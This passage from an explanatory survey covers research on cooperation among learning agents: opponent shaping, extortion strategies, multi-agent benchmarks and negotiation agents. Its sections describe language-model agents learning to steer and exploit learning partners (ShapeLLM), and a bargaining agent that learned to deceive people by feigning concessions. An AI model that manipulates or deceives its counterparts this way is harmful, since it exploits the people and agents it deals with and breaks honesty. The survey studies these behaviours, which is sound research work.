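Morri and colleagues paired this agent with a selfish learner trained by PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. Their prisoner's dilemma gives a lone defector 4 instead of 5. Two PPO agents ended up in mutual defection, with a joint payoff of 2 per round. When the new agent used only its cooperative policy, the PPO agent exploited it and scored 3.7 to the new agent's 0.7. When it switched between its two policies, the joint payoff rose to 5.99 out of a possible 6, even when the agent was still learning both policies during the encounter. This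 result is stronger than a fixed teacher's success in Coins, but the game is also easier. Defecting gains the partner only 1, so a single round of punishment deters it at any δ above 1/2.

Punishment was less useful in CleanUp-Lite, where apples grow only if somebody does the unrewarded work of cleaning a river. Two PPO agents averaged a joint score of 14, while a PPO agent averaged 18 with the purely cooperative agent and 16 with the switching agent. Each pairing had five runs and scores varied widely between runs, so it isn't clear which agent is best. Morri and colleagues suggest that switching helps less when the main difficulty is dividing up the work rather than deterring exploitation.

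### Looking one learning step ahead

A programmed switching rule works only as well as its designer's idea of what reciprocity requires. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) showed that agents could discover reciprocity for themselves, out of self-interest. Their method, LOLA, was the first form of opponent shaping.

In naive training, agent A changes its weights θ₁ in whatever direction raises its payoff V₁(θ₁, θ₂), and treats the partner's weights θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA agent instead evaluates its payoff after the partner's next learning step. If the partner is a naive learner with step size η, that step is

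Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂),

where ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to the partner's weights. A then maximizes V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). For a small step, this is approximately V₁ + (Δθ₂)ᵀ∇₂V₁. The step Δθ₂ depends on A's own weights, because what the partner learns depends on how A plays. Differentiating through that step gives A's usual gradient plus an extra term:

∇₁V₁ + η (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂.

In the extra term, ∇₂V₁ measures how a change in the partner's policy affects A's payoff, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how a change in A's policy affects the direction in which the partner learns. Their product favors changes to A's policy that steer the partner's learning to A's benefit.

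In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, this pushes A further towards defection. A gains 4 − p for each unit of extra cooperation by B, where p is A's probability of cooperating. B's gradient is −(1 + p), so B learns to defect faster the more A cooperates. The extra term is therefore −η(4 − p).

A second round changes this, because A can respond to what B did in the first. Suppose the second round counts 0.9 times as much as the first, B's second choice doesn't depend on the first round, and every choice starts with a 0.5 probability of cooperation. Let x be A's probability of cooperating in the second round if B cooperated in the first, and y the probability if B defected. A's usual gradient is −0.675 for both x and y, so naive training lowers both equally. The extra term adds 9.6η to the gradient for x and subtracts 12.4η from the gradient for y. If η is greater than about 0.07, x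 rises and y falls, so A learns to reward cooperation and punish defection.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a long repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and its partner gets −3. Two naive learners averaged −1.98. Two LOLA agents that calculated the gradients exactly averaged −1.06 and learned tit-for-tat in 81 per cent of runs. When they estimated the gradients from sampled play instead, they averaged −1.17 and learned tit-for-tat in 66 per cent.

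To calculate the extra term, A needs to know its partner's weights, payoffs, learning rule and step size. Foerster and colleagues removed the need for access to the weights by having each agent fit a model of its partner to the partner's observed moves. In a smaller version of Coins, about 80 per cent of the coins LOLA agents took were their own color when they knew each other's weights, compared with about 60 per cent when they estimated them.

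LOLA's computational requirements are a bigger obstacle for language models. The quantity ∇₁∇₂V₂ is a table with one entry for each pairing of a weight from one agent with a weight from the other. Even if each agent trained only a small adapter with 7 million weights, the table would have 49 trillion entries. Piche and colleagues ruled out LOLA for language models because its computational requirements grow with the square of the number of weights.

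LOLA also wrongly treats its partner as a naive learner when that partner is another LOLA agent. *COLA* (2022), which proposes a correction, calls the resulting behavior "arrogant" because each agent acts as if it could steer its partner without having to adapt to being steered. This behavior can lead to heavy losses in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other. A driver who goes straight earns 1 if the other swerves, but each gets −100 if they crash. Two LOLA agents each tried to make the other swerve and averaged −86.

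### Shaping without derivatives

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022), which reported the crashes in Chicken, avoids LOLA's derivatives by treating the partner's learning process as a larger game. Each step of the larger game is a whole match of the original one. After each match, the partner updates its policy by whatever method it uses, and the shaping agent chooses its own policy for the next match. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the shaping agent to maximize its total reward over 100 matches, so the agent can learn to give up reward in early matches when this changes the partner in a way that brings more reward later.

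This agent doesn't need to know its partner's payoffs or learning rule, although in the simplest games it did see the partner's current policy. However, training it takes a lot of experience, because the designer has to run the partner's learning process from the start many times.

The table shows average payoffs per round from Lu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, which has the same payoffs as Foerster and colleagues' version.

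| Pair | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| Model-free and naive | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| Model-free and LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| Model-free and model-free | −1.01 | −1.01 |

The naive learner did worse against the model-free agent than if it had defected in every round, which would have guaranteed it at least −2. The model-free agent played something like tit-for-tat until the naive learner was cooperating. It then alternated between exploiting the naive learner and defecting outright, and the naive learner updated too gradually to keep up.

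LOLA can be exploited too. Lu and colleagues' agent beat it badly when they trained the agent with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of many random variations. When they trained the agent with PPO instead, it and LOLA cooperated, scoring about −1.03 and −1.02. Foerster and colleagues had earlier found that a more elaborate version of LOLA gained nothing against the basic one, and took this as a sign that two LOLA agents might be stable together, but they had tested only gradient-based challengers.

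Lu and colleagues trained two model-free agents to cooperate with each other, but they had to pair the agent only with naive learners at first and gradually replace these with copies of the agent itself. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) also describes how agents trained against naive learners commonly exploit them, while agents trained against each other learn to reciprocate.

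### Advantage Alignment

Training against every stage of a partner's learning takes a lot of computation, and so does calculating LOLA's derivatives. In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) got a similar effect by changing a single number in an ordinary policy-gradient update.

That number is an action's advantage over the agent's usual result. The policy-gradient formula given earlier estimates it as G − b. A¹ₜ is the agent's advantage in round t, and A²ₜ is the partner's. Both depend on what the two players did in that round.

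The method assumes that the partner learns to maximize its own payoff and chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's long-run value to the partner. That value depends partly on how the agent responds later, so the agent can make an action more likely by responding in ways that make it more valuable to the partner.

Suppose the partner does something in round 3 that benefits the agent. The agent gains if the partner does this more often, and the partner will do so if it pays. The agent can make it pay by choosing actions in round 4 and afterwards that are good for the partner. When Duque and colleagues worked out the gradient and grouped the terms by the agent's own actions, the weight on the action in round t came out as

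A¹ₜ + βγA²ₜS, where S = γA¹ₜ₋₁ + γ²A¹ₜ₋₂ + … + γᵗA¹₀.

The first term is ordinary self-interest. In the second, S sums up how well the interaction has gone for the agent so far, weighting recent rounds most because the discount factor γ is below 1. A²ₜ is how much the current action benefits the partner, and β sets the weight of the second term. This term favors actions that help the partner after a good history, when S is positive, and actions that hurt the partner after a bad one.

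Suppose β = 0.5, γ = 0.9, and cooperating has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +1 for its partner. If S is 3, the weight on cooperating is −1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 × 3 = 0.35, so the agent learns to cooperate in that situation. If S is −2, the weight is −1 − 0.9 = −1.9, so the agent learns to defect more strongly than it would from self-interest alone. The weight becomes positive when S is above about 2.2.

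The first round has no history, so S is zero and the agent acts only on self-interest. It therefore opens with cooperation only if doing so increases its long-run reward, which happens once the partner has learned to reciprocate.

Duque and colleagues proved that, under a simplifying assumption about how the weights relate to the actions, LOLA's extra term also multiplies one agent's advantages by the other's. Advantage Alignment computes this product without second derivatives, so it takes little more compute than naive training. During training, it still needs the partner's rewards to estimate the partner's advantage. When the researchers tested it on a bargaining game, they made both players' valuations public so that it would not have an unfair edge over PPO. Once trained, the policy no longer needs the partner's rewards and acts only on what it observes.

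They also proved that the method does not move agents away from an equilibrium. In an equilibrium, every action that an agent uses has an advantage of zero, so the second term is zero. This keeps good equilibria stable, but mutual defection is also an equilibrium, and the method does not move two agents out of it once they have fully settled there. The variety of partners during training therefore matters a good deal.

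### Language models that learn to reciprocate

Piche and colleagues applied Advantage Alignment to small open-weight language models in the three games where naive training had made such models greedy. To keep the agents from getting stuck in defection, the researchers saved earlier versions of the adapter and used one as the partner in half of the games played.

With the payoffs used here and the β and γ from the example above, the agents learned tit-for-tat in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma. They cooperated with copies of themselves and with an agent that always cooperates. Against an agent that always defects, they lost only the first round.

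In Split No-Comm, where two agents divide hats, books and balls, the trained agents earned about 86 per cent of what full cooperation would bring, and a constant defector gained little from them. Their strategy was harsher than in the prisoner's dilemma. After a single greedy request by the partner, an agent could stay greedy for the rest of the game, much like grim trigger. In Axelrod's tournaments, this kind of strategy did badly against partners that defected only occasionally, and accidental greedy requests would cause the same problem.

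In Trust-and-Split, where agents exchange messages before dividing coins, the Advantage Alignment agents let whichever player valued the coins more take them, both when playing each other and when playing agents trained on the sum of both payoffs. Unlike the agents trained on the summed payoffs, which cooperated unconditionally, they almost always responded to a greedy partner by being greedy themselves. In one game, an agent asked for all ten coins after its partner had done so, then returned to cooperation once the partner backed down.

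Six of the eight training runs in Trust-and-Split arrived at this cooperative play. The researchers then stopped training those six agents and trained new, purely selfish agents against them. The new agents found no way to earn more by exploiting them and learned to cooperate. This is the best evidence that the agents' reciprocity resists exploitation, because the same kind of training had taught a model to exploit GPT-5 nano. The evidence applies only to the successful runs, so a developer who trained one agent this way would have to check whether the run had succeeded.

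### Language models that learn to exploit

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, applied model-free opponent shaping to language models. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) had already simplified Lu and colleagues' design to a single network whose memory carries over from one match to the next. Language models lack that kind of memory, so the new method, ShapeLLM, gives the shaping agent a prompt containing the last round's moves and a running count of each of the four outcomes.

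Both players were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and chose their moves without written reasoning or messages. The partner was a naive learner that updated its weights after every 20-round match. The shaping agent updated its weights only after five matches, to maximize its total score across all five.

Without shaping, two such models ended in mutual defection and earned 1 each per round. The shaping agent earned 3.96, close to the most the game allows, and its partner earned 0.10. Both cooperated often at the start of training. The shaping agent then cut its cooperation sharply, held it at a level that kept its partner cooperating, and finally almost stopped cooperating. It learned to exploit partners that began by cooperating about 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the time, although the less cooperative ones took longer. Giving a naive learner the same running counts did not turn it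 into an exploiter, so the extra information alone doesn't explain the result.

The partner could have earned at least 1 by defecting in every round, so it had not learned its best response. One likely reason is that an agent that almost always cooperates rarely tries defecting. This lack of exploration also delays defection in naive training.

The same method produced cooperation in the stag hunt. Two naive learners usually settled on the safe, inferior outcome and averaged 1.30, but with a shaping agent present, both players earned 3.96. The shaping agent had no reason to exploit its partner, because mutual cooperation gave it the highest payoff.

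Garcia Segura and colleagues got mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma only by changing the shaping agent's rewards so that mutual cooperation gave it the highest reward. Its partner kept the ordinary payoffs and still learned to cooperate, scoring 2.86 per round. When they instead rewarded the shaping agent with the sum of both payoffs, the equilibrium was for the shaping agent to cooperate and its partner to defect. A shaping agent's rewards largely determine how it uses its influence over its partner.

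### Larger groups, longer games and other learners

All of the experiments on language models had two players. Advantage Alignment has a version for larger groups, which replaces the partner's advantage with the sum of everyone else's, and *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) uses it to study investment. However, the formula has only one S for the whole group. S shows that the agent has done badly but not who was responsible, so the second term treats the responsible player the same as the others. Morri and colleagues kept to two players because, with only one partner, it is clear whose defection to punish.

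Duque and colleagues trained small networks for a seven-player game in which apples grow back only near other apples. They tested five copies of the trained agent alongside two greedy agents. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a selfish agent trained for a very long time scores 1, their best agent out of ten runs scored 1.63, compared with 0.94 for the best alternative.

The outcome depended heavily on β. At 0.5, most runs produced greedy agents. At 1, each agent guarded a bush, drove others away and harvested with some restraint, which gave the best score. At 2, agents left enough apples on every bush and earned the most as a group, but greedy agents could exploit them. The right value presumably depends on the game and the partners the agent will meet, and the designer has to find it by trial and error.

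The language-model games were also short, with 10 rounds for Advantage Alignment and 20 for ShapeLLM. Ten rounds are too few to show whether the trained reciprocity would avoid the memory curse, or how the occasional errors that are bound to occur in a long game would affect it.

All of these methods also depend on how the partner learns. LOLA assumes that the partner takes a gradient step of known size, and Advantage Alignment assumes that the partner's choices follow the value of its actions. The model-free agents make no such assumption in their formulas, but they learn to influence the kind of learner they trained with. An agent can't shape a partner whose weights are fixed, because that partner doesn't learn from the encounter. The agent then gains only from whatever reciprocity it has already learned.

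Garcia Segura and colleagues point out that if a deployed model keeps learning from its interactions, another agent could steer it into being exploited without access to its weights. The partner in their experiment learned this way and had no defense against being steered.

Pairing an agent with a partner that always cooperates is the clearest test of whether the agent has learned to reciprocate or to exploit, since a purely selfish agent would take everything from that partner. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with such a partner in experiments by Duque and colleagues and by Piche and colleagues. These agents had trained with copies and earlier versions of themselves, which could learn to retaliate. ShapeLLM's agent took nearly everything from a partner that always cooperated, after training with a learner that never became able to retaliate.

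## Training with varied partners and testing with strangers

An agent that has learned to reciprocate with copies of itself may still fail with a partner it has never met. The obvious remedy is to train it with many different partners. In one recent experiment, this produced cooperation without a special learning rule. The researchers attribute the cooperation to the agents first learning to extort one another.

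### How extortion works

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player who remembers only the previous round can make cooperation its partner's best response and still take the larger share. In one of their examples, player X cooperates with these probabilities:

| Previous round | Probability that X cooperates |
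|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| X cooperated, Y defected | 1/2 |
| X defected, Y cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

If the partner, Y, always cooperates, X cooperates in an average of 7 of every 11 rounds and defects in the other 4. With the usual payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, X averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11, or about 3.73, per round, and Y averages (7 × 3)/11, or about 1.91.

To see why Y can't do better by retaliating, count how often X changes its behavior. Over a long game, X must stop cooperating as often as it starts again. X stops after 2/13 of the rounds in which both cooperated and after half of those in which only X did. It starts again after 7/26 of the rounds in which only Y cooperated. If CC, CD and DC are the numbers of these three kinds of round, with X's move first, then

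(2/13)CC + (1/2)CD = (7/26)DC, and so 4CC + 13CD = 7DC.

Every 7 rounds of mutual cooperation therefore come with 4 rounds in which X exploits Y. Y scores 21 points over these 11 rounds, or 1.91 per round. Every 7 rounds in which Y exploits X come with 13 in which X exploits Y, and Y scores 35 points over these 20 rounds, or 1.75 per round. Mutual defection gives Y 1 point per round. Y's average score is always a mixture of 1.91, 1.75 and 1, so Y does best by always cooperating.

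By the same equation, X always gains three times as much as Y above the score for mutual defection. Press and Dyson call this multiple the extortion factor. They call the wider family zero-determinant strategies, after the matrix determinant that a player sets to zero to fix a linear relation between the two scores. Tit-for-tat belongs to the family, with a factor of 1. A higher factor raises X's best score towards 4.33 but lowers Y's towards 1. If Y's score fell to 1, Y would have no reason to cooperate.

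A longer memory doesn't help Y, because any strategy with a longer memory gives the same scores against X as some strategy that remembers only one round. In Press and Dyson's simulations with a factor of 5, partners that changed their strategies in small steps to raise their own scores always ended up cooperating fully, scoring 1.59 to X's 3.94. Y's only alternative is to refuse to cooperate, which lowers both scores, in the hope that X will lower its demands. The newer language models that rarely cooperated with de Melo and colleagues' extortionate partner were in effect refusing, but that partner was scripted and couldn't lower its demands in response.

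People often give in to extortion. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which an extortionate program outscored a generous one when the game was long and people knew they were playing a computer.

Extortion benefits a player only against a partner that adapts to it. Tit-for-tat forces the two scores to be equal, which is compatible with the relation an extortioner enforces only if each player scores 1. Two extortioners with fixed strategies also score 1 each.

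### From extortion to cooperation

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) found in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* that two extortioners can nevertheless end up cooperating if both are still learning. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and its partner gets −1. They trained "learning-aware" agents, which see a long series of games with the same partner, so they can observe how it learns.

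Learning-aware agents that trained with naive learners learned to extort them, even when the learning-aware agents started out always defecting. When two of these extortioners then trained against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more, and both became cooperative. But learning-aware agents that trained only with one another never stopped defecting, because they needed naive partners to learn that their own behavior could change how a partner learns.

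Training with a mixed group of partners worked best. Naive learners moved the agents from defection towards extortion, and other learning-aware agents moved them from extortion towards cooperation. This also helps explain why LOLA, which looks ahead to a partner's next learning step, produces cooperation. LOLA agents that looked a few steps ahead cooperated, but those that looked many steps ahead tried to extort each other and earned little.

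These first results used exactly calculated payoffs. For harder games, Meulemans and colleagues derived a policy-gradient method that works from sampled play. A naive learner typically plays a batch of games at once, then updates its policy. In a batch of B games, a move in one game contributes only about 1/B of that update, but the update changes how the learner plays in all B games of the next batch. The new method therefore gives each move credit for later rewards in every game, not just the one it was made in. It needs neither the partner's weights nor LOLA's second derivatives.

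With the new method, which assigns this credit correctly, networks with a long memory learned to cooperate with one another and to extort naive learners, without being told which kind of partner they faced. The same networks ended up defecting when the researchers trained them with model-free opponent shaping, which gives too much weight to the current game. Lu and colleagues had reported cooperation with that method, but they used small tables of probabilities and calculated the payoffs exactly.

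The researchers also tried a version of CleanUp-Lite where players could freeze each other for a few steps. In this game, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river. The learning-aware agents got naive learners to do more of the cleaning and to attack less. The naive learners still earned more than they did with agents trained by the older methods, because there were more apples to share. Learning-aware agents that played each other divided the cleaning more evenly. Each result came from five runs.

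### Adapting within a single game

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk, Meulemans and colleagues at Google (2026) found that this process doesn't require separate naive and learning-aware agents. They used ordinary reinforcement learning and changed only the partners.

Each agent played half of its training games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy chosen at random. A fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Games lasted 100 rounds and used the same payoffs as the earlier study. Each agent had to work out what kind of partner it faced using only that partner's moves.

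The researchers tested two training methods, a standard policy-gradient method called A2C and predictive policy improvement, which trains a network to predict the next move, observation and reward. Before each move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and shifts its choice towards the action with the higher simulated payoff. Both methods led to cooperation between learning agents in ten runs with different random seeds.

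Weis and colleagues then took the process apart to see why:

1. They trained an agent against only the random fixed strategies. It learned to identify a partner's strategy during a game and to switch to the best response. Its weights stayed the same throughout the game, and only its memory of the moves changed. This is called in-context learning.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. Because the frozen agent adapted to whatever its partner did, the new agent could teach it to accept an unequal split. The new agent earned about 0.9 points per round with predictive policy improvement and 1.25 with A2C, where mutual cooperation would have paid 1.
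3. They trained two such extortioners against each other. During a game, each responded to the other's pressure by cooperating more. Training then reinforced the change, and both became cooperative.

In the mixed pool, the random strategies keep rewarding agents for adapting to their partners. This makes the agents open to extortion, and when two agents try to extort each other, they end up cooperating.

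Two further experiments support this explanation. In one, the researchers told each agent which fixed strategy it was playing against, or that it was playing against another learner. In the other, they removed the fixed strategies altogether. Both ended in mutual defection. Telling agents more about their partners made them less cooperative because they no longer had to adapt during the game, so other agents had no way to influence them.

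The third step was less reliable with A2C. Over five runs, pairs of A2C extortioners at first moved towards cooperation, but some later fell back into mutual defection. Agents trained in the mixed pool also defected often against fixed strategies that did not reciprocate. Defection is the best response to a partner that cooperates whatever the agent does.

The networks in these experiments were small, with 128 units of memory, and processed only moves and payoffs. VentureBeat nevertheless described the method as training "an LLM agent". Meulemans told the outlet that developers could reproduce the effect with standard methods such as GRPO by giving models partners with different prompts, weights or policies. The proposal is reasonable because Piche and colleagues' language models learned to defect while training only with themselves, much like the agents without a varied pool. But Weis and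 colleagues did not test it. Their agents were also too limited to make much use of the game's fixed length, whereas a language model could count to round 100 and defect at the end.

### Melting Pot

Cooperation among agents that trained together is weak evidence of how they will treat strangers. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) built more than 80 tests of how agents behave with unfamiliar partners. Developers could train their agents in the game used for a test (the "substrate") but not with the other agents in that test (the "background population"). The researchers trained those other agents separately by reinforcement learning, so they did not have to write every one by hand.

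The tests had two main modes. Resident mode tested whether the agents kept cooperating when they were the majority and a few strangers joined them. In visitor mode, they were the minority and had to fit in with the others' conventions. A third mode filled every place with copies of one agent to show what would happen if everyone behaved the same way. For example, an agent that only harvests apples may do well among others who clean the river, but a group made up entirely of such agents will run out of apples.

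Leibo and colleagues found that agents trained to maximize the group's total reward often did worse with strangers than agents trained on their own reward. Each agent was a small network that could play only the game it had trained on.

### The Concordia contest

The NeurIPS 2024 Concordia contest applied the same design to language models. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. Players in Concordia describe in ordinary language what they want to do, and another language model acts as game master and decides what happens.

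There were five kinds of situation:

- friends choose a pub, each with a favorite
- merchants haggle over fruit
- workers decide whether to strike for higher wages
- two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders
- contestants on a reality show play games such as the prisoner's dilemma, and can talk before each one

Every entrant had to use the same model, Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model that newer ones have long since overtaken. Entrants did not train it but wrote the surrounding code, which controlled what the model remembered, what it was asked and how its answers became actions. Requiring the same model kept teams with more money from winning by using a better one, but it also means that the results apply to ways of directing one weak model, not to the abilities of language models in general.

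Teams could practice on public scenarios before submitting a final agent for 14 unseen ones, which changed the setting, the number of players and the partners. An agent's score depended on its own payoff, but the organizers designed most scenarios so that an agent could do well only by finding gains that others shared. They also included some uncooperative partners to check that agents did not cooperate blindly.

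Twenty-five teams entered. The average score was 0.426, on a scale where 0 is the lowest possible score in each scenario and 1 is the highest. Only five agents clearly beat the organizers' simple "rational agent" baseline. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behavior. Skill at persuasion was the main difference between the best agents and the baseline.

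The rankings depended on which agents were playing. The organizers rated agents with Elo, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player will beat the other. The top five agents were close at first. The leader, rated 1588, was 26 points ahead of the fifth-placed agent, a gap that predicts it would win only about 54 per cent of the time. When the five then played one another and the baseline, the former leader came last of the six, at 1433, and the agent that had been fourth won. Three other ranking methods placed the former leader fourth rather than last in this final, so its last place may partly reflect the Elo system.

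Several entrants said their agents had scored much higher in practice than in the final evaluation. Smith and colleagues suggest that these agents had overfitted to the practice scenarios. Some failures were more basic, with the model losing track of its goal or saying one thing and doing another. This makes it hard to tell how much of the low average score came from poor cooperation and how much from the model struggling with the task.

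### Measuring whether an agent adapts

An average score may not reveal that an agent treats every partner alike. Always defecting, for example, works well against other defectors. Pedersen and Crandall (2026), in *REGAETuning out of Rabbit Holes in Mixed-Motive, Contextual Bandit Problems*, therefore scored agents separately with cooperative and uncooperative partners and counted only the lower score. A score near 1 means the agent does about as well as it can with both kinds of partner.

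At each step, their agents chose among ready-made strategies instead of learning individual moves from scratch. In the prisoner's dilemma, the strategies were to always cooperate, always defect, or do something like tit-for-tat. The researchers compared two ways of exploring these options during training. In the usual method, epsilon-greedy, an agent mostly picks the option that currently looks best and occasionally picks at random. In their alternative, the agent first chooses entirely at random with every kind of training partner and learns from the results. It then repeats the same training situations, picking whatever now looks best, and learns from those results too.

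The two-stage method averaged 0.418 and epsilon-greedy averaged 0.188 across the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player stag hunt on a grid and a ten-player game about popularity. One group of epsilon-greedy agents in the prisoner's dilemma scored 0.967 with uncooperative partners but 0.059 with cooperative ones. In the stag hunt, each of the 90 epsilon-greedy agents learned a fixed strategy. Of these, 41 always hunted the hare, which one player can catch alone, and 49 always hunted the stag, which takes all three players to catch.

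Both methods used the same training partners in the same order, so meeting varied partners is not enough alone. An agent must also try different responses to them, or it may settle on one strategy before finding that another works better with some partners. Even the two-stage agents scored far below perfect, although they chose among ready-made strategies, which is much easier than inventing one. Pedersen and Crandall caution against assuming that the method would work as well without ready-made strategies.

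### When cooperative agents disagree about what is fair

The Concordia organizers chose situations in which it was clear what counts as cooperating, but in many real dealings this is unclear. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, showed that two agents who are both willing to cooperate can still fail to do so because they follow different standards of fairness.

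The problem doesn't arise with the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs, because mutual cooperation gives both the highest total and equal shares. Suppose instead that A and B share a workshop, which either can shut. In each round they can use it for a joint job, worth 4 to A and 1 to B, or for a job of B's own, worth 3 to B and nothing to A. If the workshop is shut, both get 0. Three reasonable standards lead to three different arrangements:

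| Standard | How often B does its own job | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total payoff | Never | 4 | 1 |
| Highest product of the two payoffs | One round in four | 3 | 1.5 |
| Highest payoff for the worse-off agent | Every other round | 2 | 2 |

Suppose A's developer trained it to maximize the total, B's developer trained it to help the worse-off agent, and both agents punish defection. After one round of the joint job, B turns to its own job, which it regards as its fair turn. By A's standard, B has defected to gain 3 − 1 = 2, so A shuts the workshop. If A had instead insisted on the joint job, B would have concluded that A had defected to gain 4 − 0 = 4, and B would have shut the workshop. Both agents earn 0 while the workshop is shut, although every arrangement in the table would give each at least 1.

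Stastny and colleagues tested this with Lerer and Peysakhovich's version of tit-for-tat, which learns a cooperative policy and punishes departures from it. They trained some agents to maximize the total payoff and others to penalize inequality as well. The agents played a version of Coins in which collecting a coin together gives the highest total but benefits one player more. The other player can sometimes take a coin alone. On a scale where 1 is the best result by either standard, separately trained agents scored 0.82 when both maximized the total and 0.95 when both penalized inequality.

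When the first player maximized the total and the second penalized inequality, the score fell to 0.12. When the standards were swapped, it was 0.92, presumably because each agent was then willing to give up what the other would otherwise have claimed. Different standards therefore lower the score most when each agent's standard favors that agent.

LOLA agents had a similar problem even though nobody had given them a standard. In a simple game with two good outcomes, one giving the players 4 and 1 points and the other giving them 2 each, different training runs settled on different outcomes. When paired, agents from separate runs often failed to coordinate and got nothing, although such pairs cooperated without trouble in the prisoner's dilemma.

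As a remedy, the researchers gave an agent several acceptable standards. Before punishing its partner, the agent checks whether the partner's behavior fits another of these standards, and if so it chooses again which one to follow. When the second player in Coins could accept either standard, its score with a partner that only maximized the total rose from 0.12 to 0.69. The method requires the designer to list the standards in advance and the agents to know each other's payoffs.

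Flexibility also makes an agent exploitable. If B accepts any arrangement in the table and A accepts only the first, they settle on the first and B gets 1. If A is flexible, B can get 2 by insisting on equal shares, but if A insists on the first arrangement and B on equal shares, both get 0. Developers deciding how flexible to make their agents face the same conflict as the agents. Stastny and colleagues suggest training agents to discuss which principle to use, so they can settle such disagreements before punishing each other.

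## Learning to negotiate, and making and breaking alliances

Agents that talk before they act could avoid a round of punishment, but only if they can learn to say something useful to a partner whose interests partly conflict with their own. Researchers first tested this with small neural networks that had to divide a pile of objects.

### Bargaining over objects

For *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected 5,808 written negotiations between pairs of people. Both people in a pair saw the same five to seven items, made up of books, hats and balls, and each had private values for them that added up to 10. If they reached no agreement, or reported different deals, both got 0.

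A network trained to imitate these conversations wrote fluent English but made concessions too easily. To improve it, the researchers used reinforcement learning, rewarding the agent for its own score in conversations with a fixed copy of the imitating network. When both networks learned, their language drifted away from English. The researchers also tried planning. Before each turn, the agent drafted ten possible messages, simulated five continuations of the conversation from each, and sent the message with the highest expected score. The table shows how each version did with people.

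| Agent | Agent's average score | Person's average score | Conversations ending in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| With reinforcement learning | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| With planning | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| With both | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

The agent with both improvements outscored the people it dealt with, yet it earned slightly less than the network that only imitated. It got good terms when there was a deal, but more than 40 per cent of its conversations ended without one. Outscoring a partner is a poor measure of success in a game where both sides can end up with 0. The agent had practiced on a network that usually gave in when the agent repeated a demand, but people often preferred 0 to giving in.

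The agents also learned to deceive. In one conversation, the agent valued only the two hats but began by asking for everything except the ball. It then pretended to compromise by giving up four books that were worthless to it, and scored the full 10 points. Nobody had designed this tactic. The network imitated conversations between people who were mostly honest, so it rarely produced such messages until the researchers made it pursue a high score.

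### When cheap talk fails

Those agents started with English. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) asked whether agents would invent a language if they needed one to bargain. Two agents, each with private values for the items, took turns proposing how to divide peppers, cherries and strawberries until one accepted the other's latest proposal.

The agents could communicate through two channels. On the proposal channel, an agent showed its partner the division it was proposing, which took effect if the partner accepted. On the other, it sent strings of symbols that had no meaning at the start. These messages were cheap talk, because the sender's actual proposal could be quite different from what it had signalled. When the proposal channel was closed, the partner had to accept or refuse the proposal without seeing it. The table shows how much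 of the highest possible joint reward the agents obtained.

| Each agent's reward | No communication | Cheap talk only | Both channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own payoff | 77% | 75% | 87% |
| The sum of both payoffs | 95% | 99% | 92% |

Cheap talk did not help the self-interested agents, which mostly repeated a single symbol and took turns taking everything. They bargained well once they could see each other's proposals. The agents rewarded for their combined reward did learn to use the symbols, but they had little left to gain because they got 95 per cent of the maximum even without communication.

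A selfish agent has reason to misstate what it values, so its partner learns to ignore its messages, and then there is no point in sending informative ones. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that communication breaks down in this way when interests diverge far enough. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey, discusses the result alongside a similar failure in sequential social dilemmas. But Cao and colleagues suspected that the failure was partly due to the design of their game, in which agents had no memory of earlier negotiations and so could not punish a partner whose words and proposals didn't match.

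Language models don't have to invent a language, because their words already have meanings. The models that turned greedy in Trust-and-Split were honest about their hands, but they had no reason to act on that information in a way that helped both players.

### Language models as bargainers

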